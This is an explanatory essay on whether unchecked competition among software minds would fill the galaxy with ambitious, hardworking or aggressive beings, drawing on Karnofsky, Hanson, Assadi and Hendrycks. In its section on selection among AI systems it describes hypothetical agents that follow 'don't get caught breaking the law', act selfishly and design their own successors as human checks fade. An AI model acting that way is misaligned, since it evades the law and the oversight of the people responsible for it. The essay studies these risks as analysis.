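# Whether competition among digital beings would fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive

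## The claim and the ideas behind it

A digital being is a mind that runs as software, whether it simulates a particular human or is artificial from the start. Writers on the long-run future have asked what would become of a civilisation of such beings if nothing restrained the competition among them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a short and bleak answer in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a November 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined a world full of digital beings who control everything about their environment but still face military competition from others. He wrote that we might expect strong pressures in that world for the "most ambitious, most productive, hardest-working, most aggressive" beings to populate most of the galaxy, and that they might do little except strive for resources.

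The phrase about controlling everything refers to controlling the causes of change in a society. Karnofsky had asked why no emperor or dictator ever kept a society fixed for good. Rulers die, and new generations bring new values. Governments see only a fraction of what happens in their societies. Bad weather and shortages disrupt their plans, and most modern governments want to change their societies anyway, to improve them. He thought that very advanced technology could weaken all of these causes of change. He saw no similar prospect for attack from outside, since governments of digital beings could still fight one another or bargain under the threat of war. In his scenario, war is the only source of upheaval left.

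Karnofsky said he was far from confident in this thinking and counted it among the less developed parts of a longer series on why this century might be the most important in history.

### What a digital being could do

Karnofsky had described the technology four months earlier in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He used "digital people" mainly to mean simulated humans, though he also counted descendants of humanity quite unlike us. The basic example is a computer simulation of a specific person that reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as the person would. *Digital People FAQ*, his companion piece, suggests that such a being could also work in the physical world, through a robot body with cameras for eyes or simply from a virtual office with an internet connection.

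Copying matters most for the argument about competition. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise, whereas a copied digital being starts with all the skills of the original. A digital being could copy itself hundreds of times, have each copy try a different way of learning a skill, then make more copies of the most successful one. Speed compounds the effect. Karnofsky mentions that digital beings might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain, so a great deal of history could fit into a few calendar years.

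Digital beings also need not age, so a founder or ruler could stay in charge indefinitely. Whoever controls the server can change the surroundings of the beings on it, or return a whole community to an earlier state if, for example, a religion they oppose gains ground. Digital beings can live wherever computers run, and the galaxy has plenty of the raw materials, energy and room that computers need. Settling another star would therefore be far easier for them than for biological humans.

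All this was hypothetical when Karnofsky wrote. According to the *Digital People FAQ*, the main obstacle was in neuroscience: nobody could observe a brain in enough detail to simulate it. Karnofsky bet that this would eventually become possible. He also believed that an accurate simulation of a human would be conscious, but the argument about competition does not depend on that, because a simulation with no inner experience would still act like a person and could still try to expand through space.

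### The exchange with Robin Hanson

The November passage was a reply to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In July 2021 Karnofsky had stressed how stable a digital civilisation might be. He wrote in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that whoever directs the expansion into space might decide, for many billions of years, who rules the settlements and which values they hold. He called this lock-in. Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the argument ignored costs.

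Hanson (2021), in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, started from his book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of simulated humans called "ems" (short for brain emulations). Ems do almost all the work, including building, powering and cooling the computers they run on, and most of them must work most of the time just to earn enough to survive. A government that wants to freeze such a society has to pay for spies and restrict news and contacts that would have been useful to its workers. Rival societies that do neither will outcompete it. Resetting the population to an earlier state costs even more, because the restored workers know only how to work in an economy that no longer exists. Hanson conceded that a ruler could cheaply keep things fixed if they had little bearing on productivity, such as the colour of the virtual wallpaper.

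Hanson also named two situations in which his objection fails. A government that spans the whole civilisation faces no outside competitor. And where defence takes far fewer resources than attack, an isolated local government can be wasteful and still survive. Hanson said he did worry about such cases. Karnofsky answered in the comments under Hanson's post that either situation, or a small group of closely coordinated governments, would worry him much more once the technology for resetting a settlement existed. He added that a partial reset might restore the minds but keep the results of research, and so reduce competitiveness less than a full reset would.

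By November Karnofsky had accepted that competition might well persist, and had noticed that its outcome could be as predictable as lock-in. But his passage is about military competition, whereas Hanson's losers fail because their costs are too high, even if no one attacks them. Karnofsky's list probably includes both "hardest-working" and "most aggressive" because the first comes from Hanson's economics and the second from the threat of war.

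The worry is older than this exchange. Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier of interstellar settlement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about futures shaped by unchecked competition in 2004.

### Three futures, and why the fighting might stop

Karnofsky gave several reasons why military competition might die out.

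- One power could win early. The first to build AI that automates research might be only a few months ahead, and yet gain the equivalent of several centuries of science and technology. It could then take control of Earth, and since nobody has found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, no attacker would remain.
- The major powers might see this danger coming and negotiate. They could divide up the galaxy and promise, perhaps enforceably, to stay out of each other's territory.
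- Space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever settles a place keeps it.

A mixture of these conditions could be enough. If attacks are possible but risky and expensive, for example, the powers might leave each other alone for fear of starting a war. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, arrives at much the same list. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid one without a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence.

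Karnofsky divides the long run into three kinds of future. In one, a government, a coalition or a negotiated settlement removes every source of instability and makes chosen features of society permanent. In another, military competition continues and the ambitious and aggressive fill the galaxy, without anyone having decided that they should. In the third, change is open-ended and events stay unpredictable, perhaps because someone took deliberate steps to block the other two outcomes and protect diversity. He gave no real probabilities, though he once supposed that the three were equally likely for the sake of arguing that a century which settles the matter would be important.

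He did suggest a reason to think openness is fragile. A society that declines to lock itself in can change its mind at any later date, whereas a few years under a government that favours lock-in may be enough to make lock-in permanent. This argument assumes that permanent lock-in is technically possible, a claim that a later report, *AGI and lock-in*, defends at length.

### Selection, fitness and subsistence

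The prediction that competition would fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings rests on a few ideas from biology and economics. Selection is the change in a population's make-up when some inherited traits lead to more copies or more territory than others. Fitness is how fast a type of being multiplies or gains resources relative to its rivals, not how healthy or good it is.

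To see how selection works, suppose that two types of digital being start with 1,000 copies each. Every year, one type doubles its numbers and the other grows by half. After ten years the faster type has 1,024,000 members and the slower about 57,700, so the faster type has gone from half the population to about 95 per cent. This happened without anyone planning it or attacking the slower type, which itself grew more than fiftyfold.

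The winning type need not be better off, either. Assadi gives the example of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. After thousands of years of these conflicts, nearly everyone farmed, though most people would probably not have chosen that outcome.

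Subsistence is the income that just covers a being's running and replacement. For a digital being, the main expense is computing. Suppose a year of server time costs 100 and a worker earns 150. An extra copy then earns 50 more than it costs, so somebody makes one, and then another. The copies compete for the same work, and wages fall until copying stops being profitable, at about 100. A being that works less than its neighbours then cannot pay for its server. Hanson expects this result for his ems. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, fierce competition and easy copying leave most of them at essentially subsistence level.

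Modern readers may find this implausible because the best-known prediction of this kind failed. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population growth would keep most people poor, but Bostrom (2009) explains that economies grew faster, and populations more slowly, than Malthus and his followers expected. When Bostrom wrote, world population was growing at just over 1 per cent a year, while the world economy had averaged about 3 per cent growth a year over three decades. People in rich countries had begun to have fewer children, the opposite of what would maximize their evolutionary fitness, and biological evolution needs many generations to catch up with such a change.

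Raising children takes years of effort, and copying would remove that limit on population growth. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky argued that a machine for copying adults would restore the old link between more output and more people. He also mentioned a possible "dystopian race" in which people make as many copies of themselves as they can to try to take over the population. Assadi adds that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population can then catch up with it. Both arguments assume that nobody limits copying. The *Digital People FAQ* describes a possible law requiring anyone who makes a copy to guarantee it a reasonably long life, which would make copies more expensive and slow the fall in wages.

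### Five claims in one sentence

Karnofsky's sentence about the galaxy runs together several claims, and the evidence for one of them may be no help with another.

The claim first requires that selection occur. Beings in the galaxy must differ, pass their differences to their copies, and multiply at different rates because of those differences. A single early victor could prevent this by leaving no rivals. Ending war would not be enough, because societies that never fight can still grow at different rates while there is empty space to grow into. In this respect, Karnofsky's condition is narrower than it needs to be.

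Another claim is that selection rewards ambition, in the sense of wanting more resources. Ambition is the easiest of the traits to connect with fitness. Hanson wrote in *The Great Filter* that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". Assadi describes a version that goes well beyond ambition, in which agents that want resources for anything besides making more of themselves gradually lose out. A being might want a thousand star systems to fill them with music one day, and it is not obvious that it would expand more slowly than one that wants the systems for their own sake.

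Hard work is a different trait, and the argument for it depends on beings living at subsistence. In a crowded economy, a being earns barely enough to cover its running costs, so idleness is fatal. A settler with a whole star and only a few copies to support earns far more than it needs to run, so an idle year would slow its growth but not kill it. The claim that the hardest-working win is therefore strongest for places that have already filled up. Productivity, which Karnofsky lists separately, can substitute for long hours until a being has to compete with a copy of itself that is just as productive and works longer.

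Aggression means taking from others, and it benefits an attacker only if it can expect to gain more than it loses by attacking. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars and no known inhabitants besides us, so a very ambitious being could expand for a long time without taking from anyone. If defence also requires far fewer resources than attack, beings that start wars waste resources that their peaceful rivals use to grow, and selection works against them. Karnofsky himself lists easy defence as a reason military competition might end. "Aggressive" depends more than the other adjectives in his sentence on facts about weapons and distances that nobody yet knows.

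The last claim is that the winners fill most of the galaxy. A trait can have an advantage without becoming that common. In the invented example above, the faster-growing type held 57 per cent of the population after one year and 95 per cent after ten, so the result depends on how long the race lasts as well as on the difference in growth. Karnofsky estimated that reaching the outer edge of the Milky Way would take roughly 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and thought this was probably a massive overestimate. Even over such a long period, a small advantage may not become overwhelming. Beings in a race for new stars cannot keep doubling every year, because no ship can travel faster than light, and if all the competitors travel at nearly the same top speed, the most ambitious may reach the far side of the galaxy only slightly ahead of everyone else.

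## How selection would act on minds that can be copied

Selection can act on any population, whether of animals or programs, in which individuals differ, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes these three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. The paper is about the AI systems of the coming decades, but the same conditions apply to digital beings settling a galaxy.

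### The three conditions in software

Variation is the condition for natural selection that digital beings are most likely to lack. Hendrycks expects AI systems to differ because their users want different things. An army needs agents for defence, while a company needs agents that make a profit. A group of specialists also usually does better than a uniform group. But he describes a case in which one laboratory finds a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. That laboratory's researchers would then shape nearly every AI agent in the world. Hendrycks thinks this is highly improbable, but it would leave selection little variation to act on, even in an enormous population. Exact copying within a lineage could also limit variation.

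Inheritance is much stronger in software than in biology. A child gets half its genes from each parent and may reject the opinions of both, whereas a copied mind starts with all the memories, skills and values of the original. Hendrycks points out that inheritance requires only resemblance, not exact copying, so a new AI system inherits traits if its makers imitate an older system or reuse its training data. A firm that scraps its own design and copies a competitor's spreads the competitor's traits.

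The third condition, unequal multiplication, depends on money, because every copy needs a computer to run on. A being that earns more than its rivals, or costs less to run, can pay for more copies. A reader commenting under Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* gave the example of a simulated worker who does the same job with 10 per cent less processing power. Companies would have no reason to hire anyone else, and copies of that worker could take over a whole industry. The worker's efficiency raises its fitness without any ambition on its part.

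### How a small advantage grows

The replicator equation describes what follows when all three conditions hold:

dx/dt = x(f − F)

Here x is the share of the population belonging to one type, f is that type's growth rate, and F is the average growth rate of the population. The left-hand side is the rate at which the share changes. A type gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly. If there are only two types, with growth rates f and g, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g). The share then changes fastest when the two types are equally common, and very slowly when one is rare.

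Suppose one lineage of digital beings grows at 11 per cent a year and a rival grows at 10 per cent, both compounding continuously, and the slower one starts out 1,000 times as large. After t years, the ratio of the faster lineage's size to the slower's has been multiplied by e^(0.01t). They are equal in size when 0.01t equals the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, which takes about 690 years. After another 690 years, the faster lineage is about 1,000 times as large as the slower one.

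| Years | Faster to slower | Share of the faster lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 230 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 460 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 690 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 920 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,150 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,380 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The faster lineage would be hardly noticeable for the first two centuries. The time it needs to catch up is inversely proportional to the gap in growth rates. If the gap were a tenth of a percentage point, catching up would take about 6,900 years, which is still short compared with the time it takes to cross a galaxy. The calculation assumes that the gap lasts. If the slower lineage also learns to grow at 11 per cent, the shares stop changing.

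It also leaves out the limited supply of matter. By year 1,380, the faster lineage would have grown by a factor of about 10^66. Hanson uses an estimate of roughly 10^70 atoms in our galaxy. Even if the lineage had started with a single member, that would leave about 10,000 atoms for each being, so growth at these rates has to stop long before then.

Selection can continue after overall growth stops, because only the difference between growth rates enters the equation. If crowding reduced both rates by 10.5 percentage points, the first lineage would grow by half a per cent a year, the second would shrink by half a per cent, and their shares would change exactly as in the table. But crowding may affect the two differently. A type that fills empty land quickly could do badly in a crowded economy where beings survive by needing little.

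### Copies multiply faster than territory

Expanding into space does not remove the limit. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so its yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 10 per cent after 30 years, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A population growing at 1 per cent a year therefore grows faster than its territory from year 300 onwards. The limit is tighter in a flat galaxy like ours, because once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, a growing share of it is empty space.

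Early settlers might own so much that crowding takes a very long time to develop. But resources per being eventually fall, and income falls with them until it approaches subsistence, unless something restrains copying or the wealth obtainable from each atom can rise without limit. Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) argues that wealth per atom cannot rise without limit. Even if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, which he considers impossible with the atoms available.

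The remaining limit on population growth is restraint. Rich countries already have fewer children than they could afford, but Hanson doubts that this will last, because some groups, such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, have grown much faster than their neighbours. He argues that such groups will eventually outgrow the economy unless strong central controls prevent it. Voluntary restraint by 99 per cent of the population would only delay this, since the other 1 per cent would become the majority.

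A reader of the post objected that universal freedom to reproduce is an unlikely assumption. The reader expected those in charge to restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems, and to leave it free mainly where few want children anyway. Some parts of the universe might then be crowded and poor while others hold stable, prosperous populations. That seems possible as long as the crowded regions cannot expand into the prosperous ones.

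### Hanson's upload economics

Hanson (1994) had reached the same conclusion fifteen years earlier by studying a labour market. *If Uploads Come First* imagines a contract lawyer who is an "upload", Hanson's term at the time for a simulated human. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having copies, and agrees if she expects the copy's wages to cover a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can pay for itself by borrowing the price of its own computer and repaying the loan from its wages. Copying therefore remains attractive until wages fall to the lawyer's minimum.

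Most uploads might refuse to make copies on these terms, but Hanson's argument holds even if only a few accept, provided there are too many of them to form a cartel. Wages for contract lawyers then drop to about the lowest level that any competent upload will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same person.

Hanson argued that today's values would keep wages from falling to subsistence, because few capable people would choose to work for a bare living, but that selection would change those values. As wages fell, only people who found even a hard life worth having would keep making copies, and their copies would inherit that attitude. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, since copies of such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. In ordinary human populations,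 the world changes too quickly for selection on values to keep up, but Hanson thought fast copying would let it catch up.

Hanson's account of the eventual winners differs from Karnofsky's. He expected selection to favour whatever brings a lineage of copies the highest long-term financial return. Beings who are reluctant to copy themselves lose out. Those who copy themselves wildly because they like the idea of company surge in number at first, but they lose out too. The successful lineages invest in skills, and even in leisure when it is profitable. They also worry less about death, and regard the loss of a short-lived copy much as people today regard forgetting what happened at a party. These winners are ambitious in a patient, calculating way, but aggression plays almost no part in their success, and Hanson saw no clear military consequences beyond cheaper soldiers and the general danger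 of sudden change.

Hanson (2016) made the prediction more exact in *The Age of Em*. Once about 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each kind of job would cover the cost of running the computer, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Each copy's share of the training cost almost disappears when copying is cheap. If training one em costs a million dollars and a million copies then do the job, each copy has to recover one dollar.

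Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human. Members perhaps work 12 hours of each subjective day. He predicts that they will be smart, conscientious and agreeable, and often married and religious. He also expects ems to stay at home, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would find a physical journey across a city very slow, and a journey to another star far worse. An em economy would thus favour hard workers in crowded cities, and it is far from clear that they would be the ones to settle the galaxy.

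### Objections to the em economy

In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent when he allows for the chance that they do not. He assumes, for example, that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. That assumption looks much weaker now than it did in 2016. His predictions about personality depend on it because they treat ems as copies of humans, but the argument about wages does not, since an AI system that can do a person's job can also be copied.

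Alexander's own criticism is that Hanson often assumes a more competitive world will adopt the most efficient practices. He finds this dangerous, and compares it with the reasoning of John Watkins, an engineer who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. English spelling is inefficient, but competition has not removed it because it inconveniences each user only slightly, and anyone who changed it alone would have much more trouble. Digital beings could keep many habits of this kind.

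The economist Bryan Caplan accepts the central mechanism but disputes what selection would produce. In a post on Econlib, he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it applies well once minds can be copied like software. In a 2016 post on the same site, he argues that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and that beings selected for such docility would pose no serious threat to mankind.

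If Caplan is right, an economy of digital beings could select against both ambition and aggression. Much depends on who decides which minds to copy. If owners decide, they will copy the minds most useful to them. Ambition raises fitness once beings control their own copying and keep what they earn, as Hanson's lawyer does.

Caplan also rejects Hanson's estimate that an em economy would double every month. He expects planning rules, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow it down, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Slow growth would delay the crowding of the galaxy but would not protect wages, because income per being falls whenever population grows faster than the economy.

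### Why recent history hides the pressure

People in rich countries see little evidence of such pressure around them. Assadi accepts that many modern practices survive even though they seem to put their users at a disadvantage. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He considers nuclear power generally safer, and looser rules might strengthen these countries' economies. Some constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit.

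He gives two reasons not to extrapolate from this. The first is that incomes are now above subsistence, which lets people make unprofitable choices, but this gap may not last. The second is that technology changes quickly. A practice that works best with one technology needs time to displace its competitors, and in recent history the technology has changed before that could happen. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only if the next war is very different. If progress slows or ends, there will be enough time for selection to work.

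A lineage's advantage can be hard to notice over 250 years, roughly the length of the industrial era so far. In that time the faster lineage in the table would grow from 0.1 per cent of the population to a little over 1 per cent, and a historian might reasonably conclude that its advantage did not matter.

Farming had much longer to spread, displacing foraging over thousands of years. Foragers who lost their land had to move away, die or become farmers. Those who became farmers spread the practice without passing on the genes of the people who invented it, so selection can change how a society lives even where its members survive. Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it and Stone Age people had no way to agree on anything else. But farming's advantage in food per acre was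 unusually large, and smaller advantages may not have such sweeping results.

Selection pressure could return among digital beings in two ways. Fast copying could let selection keep pace with a changing world, as Hanson expects, or technological change could slow or stop, which Assadi raises as a possibility but does not predict. Assadi thinks digital minds might become more focused on their jobs, enjoy them more or fear failure more, and lose traits with no competitive use, as whales lost their feet. He adds that stopping the competition later might not undo this, because it would already have shaped the values of the beings who then chose the future.

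### What self-copying programs have done

Researchers can observe selection among very simple programs. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. He started it with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. The system introduced random errors and deleted old or faulty programs to make room, but Ray set no goal for the programs.

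Shorter programs soon appeared and spread, since they took less time to copy. Some shrank to 45 instructions by losing their copying code, and used that of neighbouring programs instead. These parasites multiplied until resistant hosts evolved. Later programs exploited the parasites by capturing their processor time. The parasites gained by taking from others, much as Karnofsky's aggressive beings would, but they could not fill the memory alone because they needed hosts to reproduce.

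In later work with a similar system, Avida, Claus Wilke and colleagues found that when copying errors were frequent, fast-copying programs could lose to slower ones whose offspring tolerated errors better (*Nature*, 2001). In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without any programs written to copy themselves. They mixed short random programs, joined them in pairs and let each pair run and rewrite itself. Self-copying programs tended to emerge and spread.

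These experiments confirm that selection can occur without living bodies or a designer choosing which traits to favor. But they are a poor guide to the character of digital beings, because a program of a few dozen instructions cannot foresee a shortage, sign a treaty or decide to make fewer copies of itself.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applies the argument to much more capable software. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, a male lion often kills cubs fathered by other males, which lets him mate with their mother sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

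Hendrycks imagines some AI agents that follow the rule "don't break the law" and others that follow the weaker rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second kind has more options and will generally perform better, so companies under competitive pressure will tend to adopt it. As these agents take over more decisions, humans check them less, and the agents begin to design their own successors. Hendrycks adds that selection depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and that many generations of AI could pass within minutes. He acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this competitive struggle.

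Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. Selection for selfishness in this sense could produce systems that spread because customers like them, without necessarily being aggressive in the way Karnofsky meant.

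The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development so far resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. People with foresight choose which systems to copy, and they may choose docile ones, as breeders of dogs and cattle did. Even a ruthless market would then not necessarily reward selfish traits. Hendrycks would reply that buyers can only select for what they can see, and that an agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that AI systems could become very dangerous if they reproduced on their own, with no human choosing among them. Digital beings who settled a distant star and made their own copies there would be reproducing in this way.

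## The race at the edge of an expanding settlement

In his 1998 paper, Hanson worked out the mathematics of selection among settlers who spread from star to star. Ten years later, he used the same model in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* to sketch how our descendants might live a million years from now.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, used selection in 1983 to argue for nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's claim. They reasoned that aggressive civilisations would not survive long after developing apocalyptic weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to settle much of the galaxy. They thought every state and every individual in such a civilisation would have to be peaceful. This condition is demanding, because a single aggressive group that survived and left could expand while the others stayed at home. Hanson wanted to replace such arguments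 with a model in which settlers choose among many strategies and the fastest strategies take over the frontier.

### What Hanson assumes

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, which are places rich in usable matter and energy, such as a star system, a comet or the centre of a star cluster. A seed is a craft that carries what it needs to start a colony at an oasis and later launch more craft. It could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. It has no human crew, but it might carry a single mind or the information for building trillions of them.

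His main assumptions are these:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and no aliens stand in the way.
- Technology has almost stopped improving, and everyone has nearly the same technology. Hanson sees no other way to say anything about so distant a date, because nobody can foresee inventions but we can already foresee some physical limits.
- Each oasis has a limited stock of quickly usable resources, and neighbouring oases gain little from pooling theirs.
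- Development is destructive, so later arrivals cannot quickly reuse what the first colonists consumed.
- Seeds can travel several light years but cannot reliably cross a million in one voyage. Most fail on the way, and the risk grows with distance, so the fastest way to go very far is to stop often and build new seeds.
- Conquest rarely pays, so whoever reaches an empty oasis first can keep it.

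The frontier's advantage may depend on the assumption about pooling. Hanson concedes that in recent history people far behind a frontier have competed well with people on it, which he attributes to economies of scale that his model leaves out. If a crowded central region could build much better ships than any frontier colony, the frontier might lose its lead. Later, better ships could also overtake early settlers if the region around Earth were still innovating quickly.

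The model also requires personalities to differ, persist from one generation of colonists to the next, and compete over many generations. These are Lewontin's conditions again, with the founding of new colonies in place of births. Hanson uses "personality" to mean any lasting tendency in a colonist's goals, plans or behaviour.

The number of generations depends on how far a seed can travel. The far side of our galaxy is roughly 75,000 light years away. Colonists who travel 100 light years at a time would need 750 generations to get there. With a range of 10,000 light years, they would need only eight, so there would be much less opportunity for selection.

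### From one seed to the next

A seed lands at an untouched oasis and starts turning raw material into mines, factories, generators and sensors. This equipment is the colony's capital, and it can build more of itself. Growth slows as the best material runs out, and eventually the colony gains more by using up its capital to make new seeds than by growing further. It then launches nearly all its seeds at about the same time. Most break down or collide with stray matter. The few that survive land and repeat the cycle.

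Hanson describes the physical side of this cycle with five functions. A seed's hardness is its ability to withstand the dangers of its flight.

| Function | What it gives | In the 1998 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis | The number and type of oases in each region | Assumed uniform |
| Growth | A colony's resources after s years at an oasis | R(s) |
| Cost | The price of one more seed with speed v and hardness h | C |
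| Mortality | How many seeds must leave for one to survive a flight of x light years | A |
| Targeting | The chance that an arriving seed gains an empty oasis | Q |

A colony that waits s years can launch N = R/C seeds. Dividing by A gives the number that it can expect to survive the flight:

G = N/A = R(s) / (C × A)

One generation lasts T = s + x/v years, where s is the wait at the oasis and x/v is the flight time. The lineage therefore advances at an average speed of x/T.

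### Speed against numbers

At the leading edge, the outermost zone of settlement, every oasis ahead is empty and Q equals 1. Hanson finds that colonists there would go as fast as they can without dying out, rather than have as many surviving offspring as they can. They maximise x/T on the condition that G is at least 1, and this brings G down to exactly 1. On average, only one seed from each colony survives to found another, as with many plants.

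An invented example shows why. Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light, and that half of the surviving seeds fail every 10 light years. A new colony spends 50 years setting up before it has the resources to build its first seed. The number it could build then doubles every 10 years until year 150, when the best material runs out. The next two doublings take another 150 years. The table gives the distance at which a colony can expect exactly one seed to survive.

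| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance (light years) | Flight (years) | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 16 | 40 | 80 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 1,024 | 100 | 200 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 120 | 240 | 0.22 |

Colonists who leave at year 90 make short flights and spend too much of their time setting up. Those who wait until year 300 add 150 years to every generation and gain only 20 light years of range.

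A rival lineage might also launch 1,024 seeds at year 150 but send them only 80 light years. One seed in 256 survives that distance, so each colony has four surviving offspring instead of one. But the rival's average speed is only 0.26 times the speed of light, and after 10,000 years it is about 280 light years behind. By then the faster lineage has taken the best oases in its path. Whenever a lineage has more survivors than it needs to continue, some of its members could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, and their descendants would become the new leading edge.

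Hanson derives a general rule for the best time to leave. Under the fastest strategy, the waiting time multiplied by the colony's growth rate at launch equals the distance multiplied by the failure rate per light year at landing. In the example, the two products are equal when growth is about 4.6 per cent a year. Growth drops from about 7 per cent to less than 1 per cent at year 150, passing through 4.6 per cent, so the colony should launch then.

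Under this rule, if the failure rate per light year is constant, even colonists at the leading edge never launch until their growth has begun to slow. Hanson infers that settlers with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had slowed.

They would also give up a great deal for sturdy seeds. Doubling the seeds' hardness in the example would let one in 32 survive 100 light years, instead of one in 1,024. In Hanson's own illustration, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

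After a long race, everyone at the leading edge follows nearly the same strategy and spends very little on anything else. If a lineage in the example spent half its capital on music, it could launch only 512 seeds and fly only 90 light years at a time. After 100,000 years it would be about 1,300 light years behind. Hanson calls these colonists "rapacious and hardscrapple", meaning they use up their surroundings and do without luxuries.

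This supports Karnofsky's terms "most ambitious" and "hardest-working" better than his "most aggressive". Colonists at the front probably interact little, because each can head for an empty oasis. On Hanson's assumptions, fighting is more useful farther back.

These results apply most directly to a flat front. With a round front, the region ahead is larger than the region behind, so more than one seed per colony has to survive. Hanson expects colonists to adjust by staying longer at oases and flying more slowly. They would also slow down near the edge of the galaxy to build up reserves for the emptier space beyond.

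### How crowding changes the strategy

Behind the leading edge, a seed may arrive at a place that is already occupied. How crowded a region becomes depends on where colonists send their seeds, which depends on how crowded they expect each region to be. Hanson uses two equations to make these expectations match the actual crowding.

The strategy equation gives the value of a landing:

U(here) = the largest possible value of G × Q × U(there)

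Here U is the value a colonist places on a seed landing successfully at a particular place and time. It depends on how many offspring survive the next flight, how likely each is to find an empty oasis, and how much a landing there is worth. The colonist chooses the waiting time, distance, speed and hardness that maximize the product of these three factors.

The flow equation keeps count of the colonies:

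new colonies per year there = new colonies per year here × G × Q

The full version also corrects for how the colonists' paths spread out or bunch together. In a solution, colonists respond as well as they can to the crowding they expect, and their choices produce exactly that crowding.

Hanson looks for solutions that, far from the starting point, keep their shape as they move outwards, like a wave. Seeds always fly faster than this wave, because the wave's speed includes the time they spend at oases. Each generation tends to fall farther behind the leading edge, and its colonies stay longer at each oasis. They try poorer oases as the good ones fill up, and put more resources into finding out which ones are still free.

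Colonists in such a wave are also extremely patient investors. They value a late return as much as an early one, provided it keeps up with the wave. Their patience makes them more like the successful lineages in Hanson's upload economy, who cared about long-term returns, than like raiders.

### Risk and cooperation among those who fall behind

Many colonists fall behind the leading edge through bad luck, even if they use the best strategy. If competition has been only moderate, Hanson expects the region behind the front to hold a mixture of fast but unlucky lineages and slightly slower ones. He thinks intense competition is more likely, in which case lineages that give up easily disappear from the area near the front, and those that remain are good at catching up.

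These colonists come to favor risk. Suppose that landing at the front is worth 100, landing 10 light years behind it is worth 50, and landing 20 light years behind it is worth 25. A colonist 10 light years behind can keep its position or try a risky design that is equally likely to return it to the front or set it back another 10 light years. The gamble is worth 62.5 on average, compared with 50 for keeping its position, so the colonist takes it.

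Colonists at the front accept the loss of most of their seeds for a different reason. When a lineage has copies in many places, the losses of single seeds average out, so it can treat each one as minor. Losses from a danger that threatened a whole region at once would not average out, and Hanson expects colonists to tolerate such a danger less.

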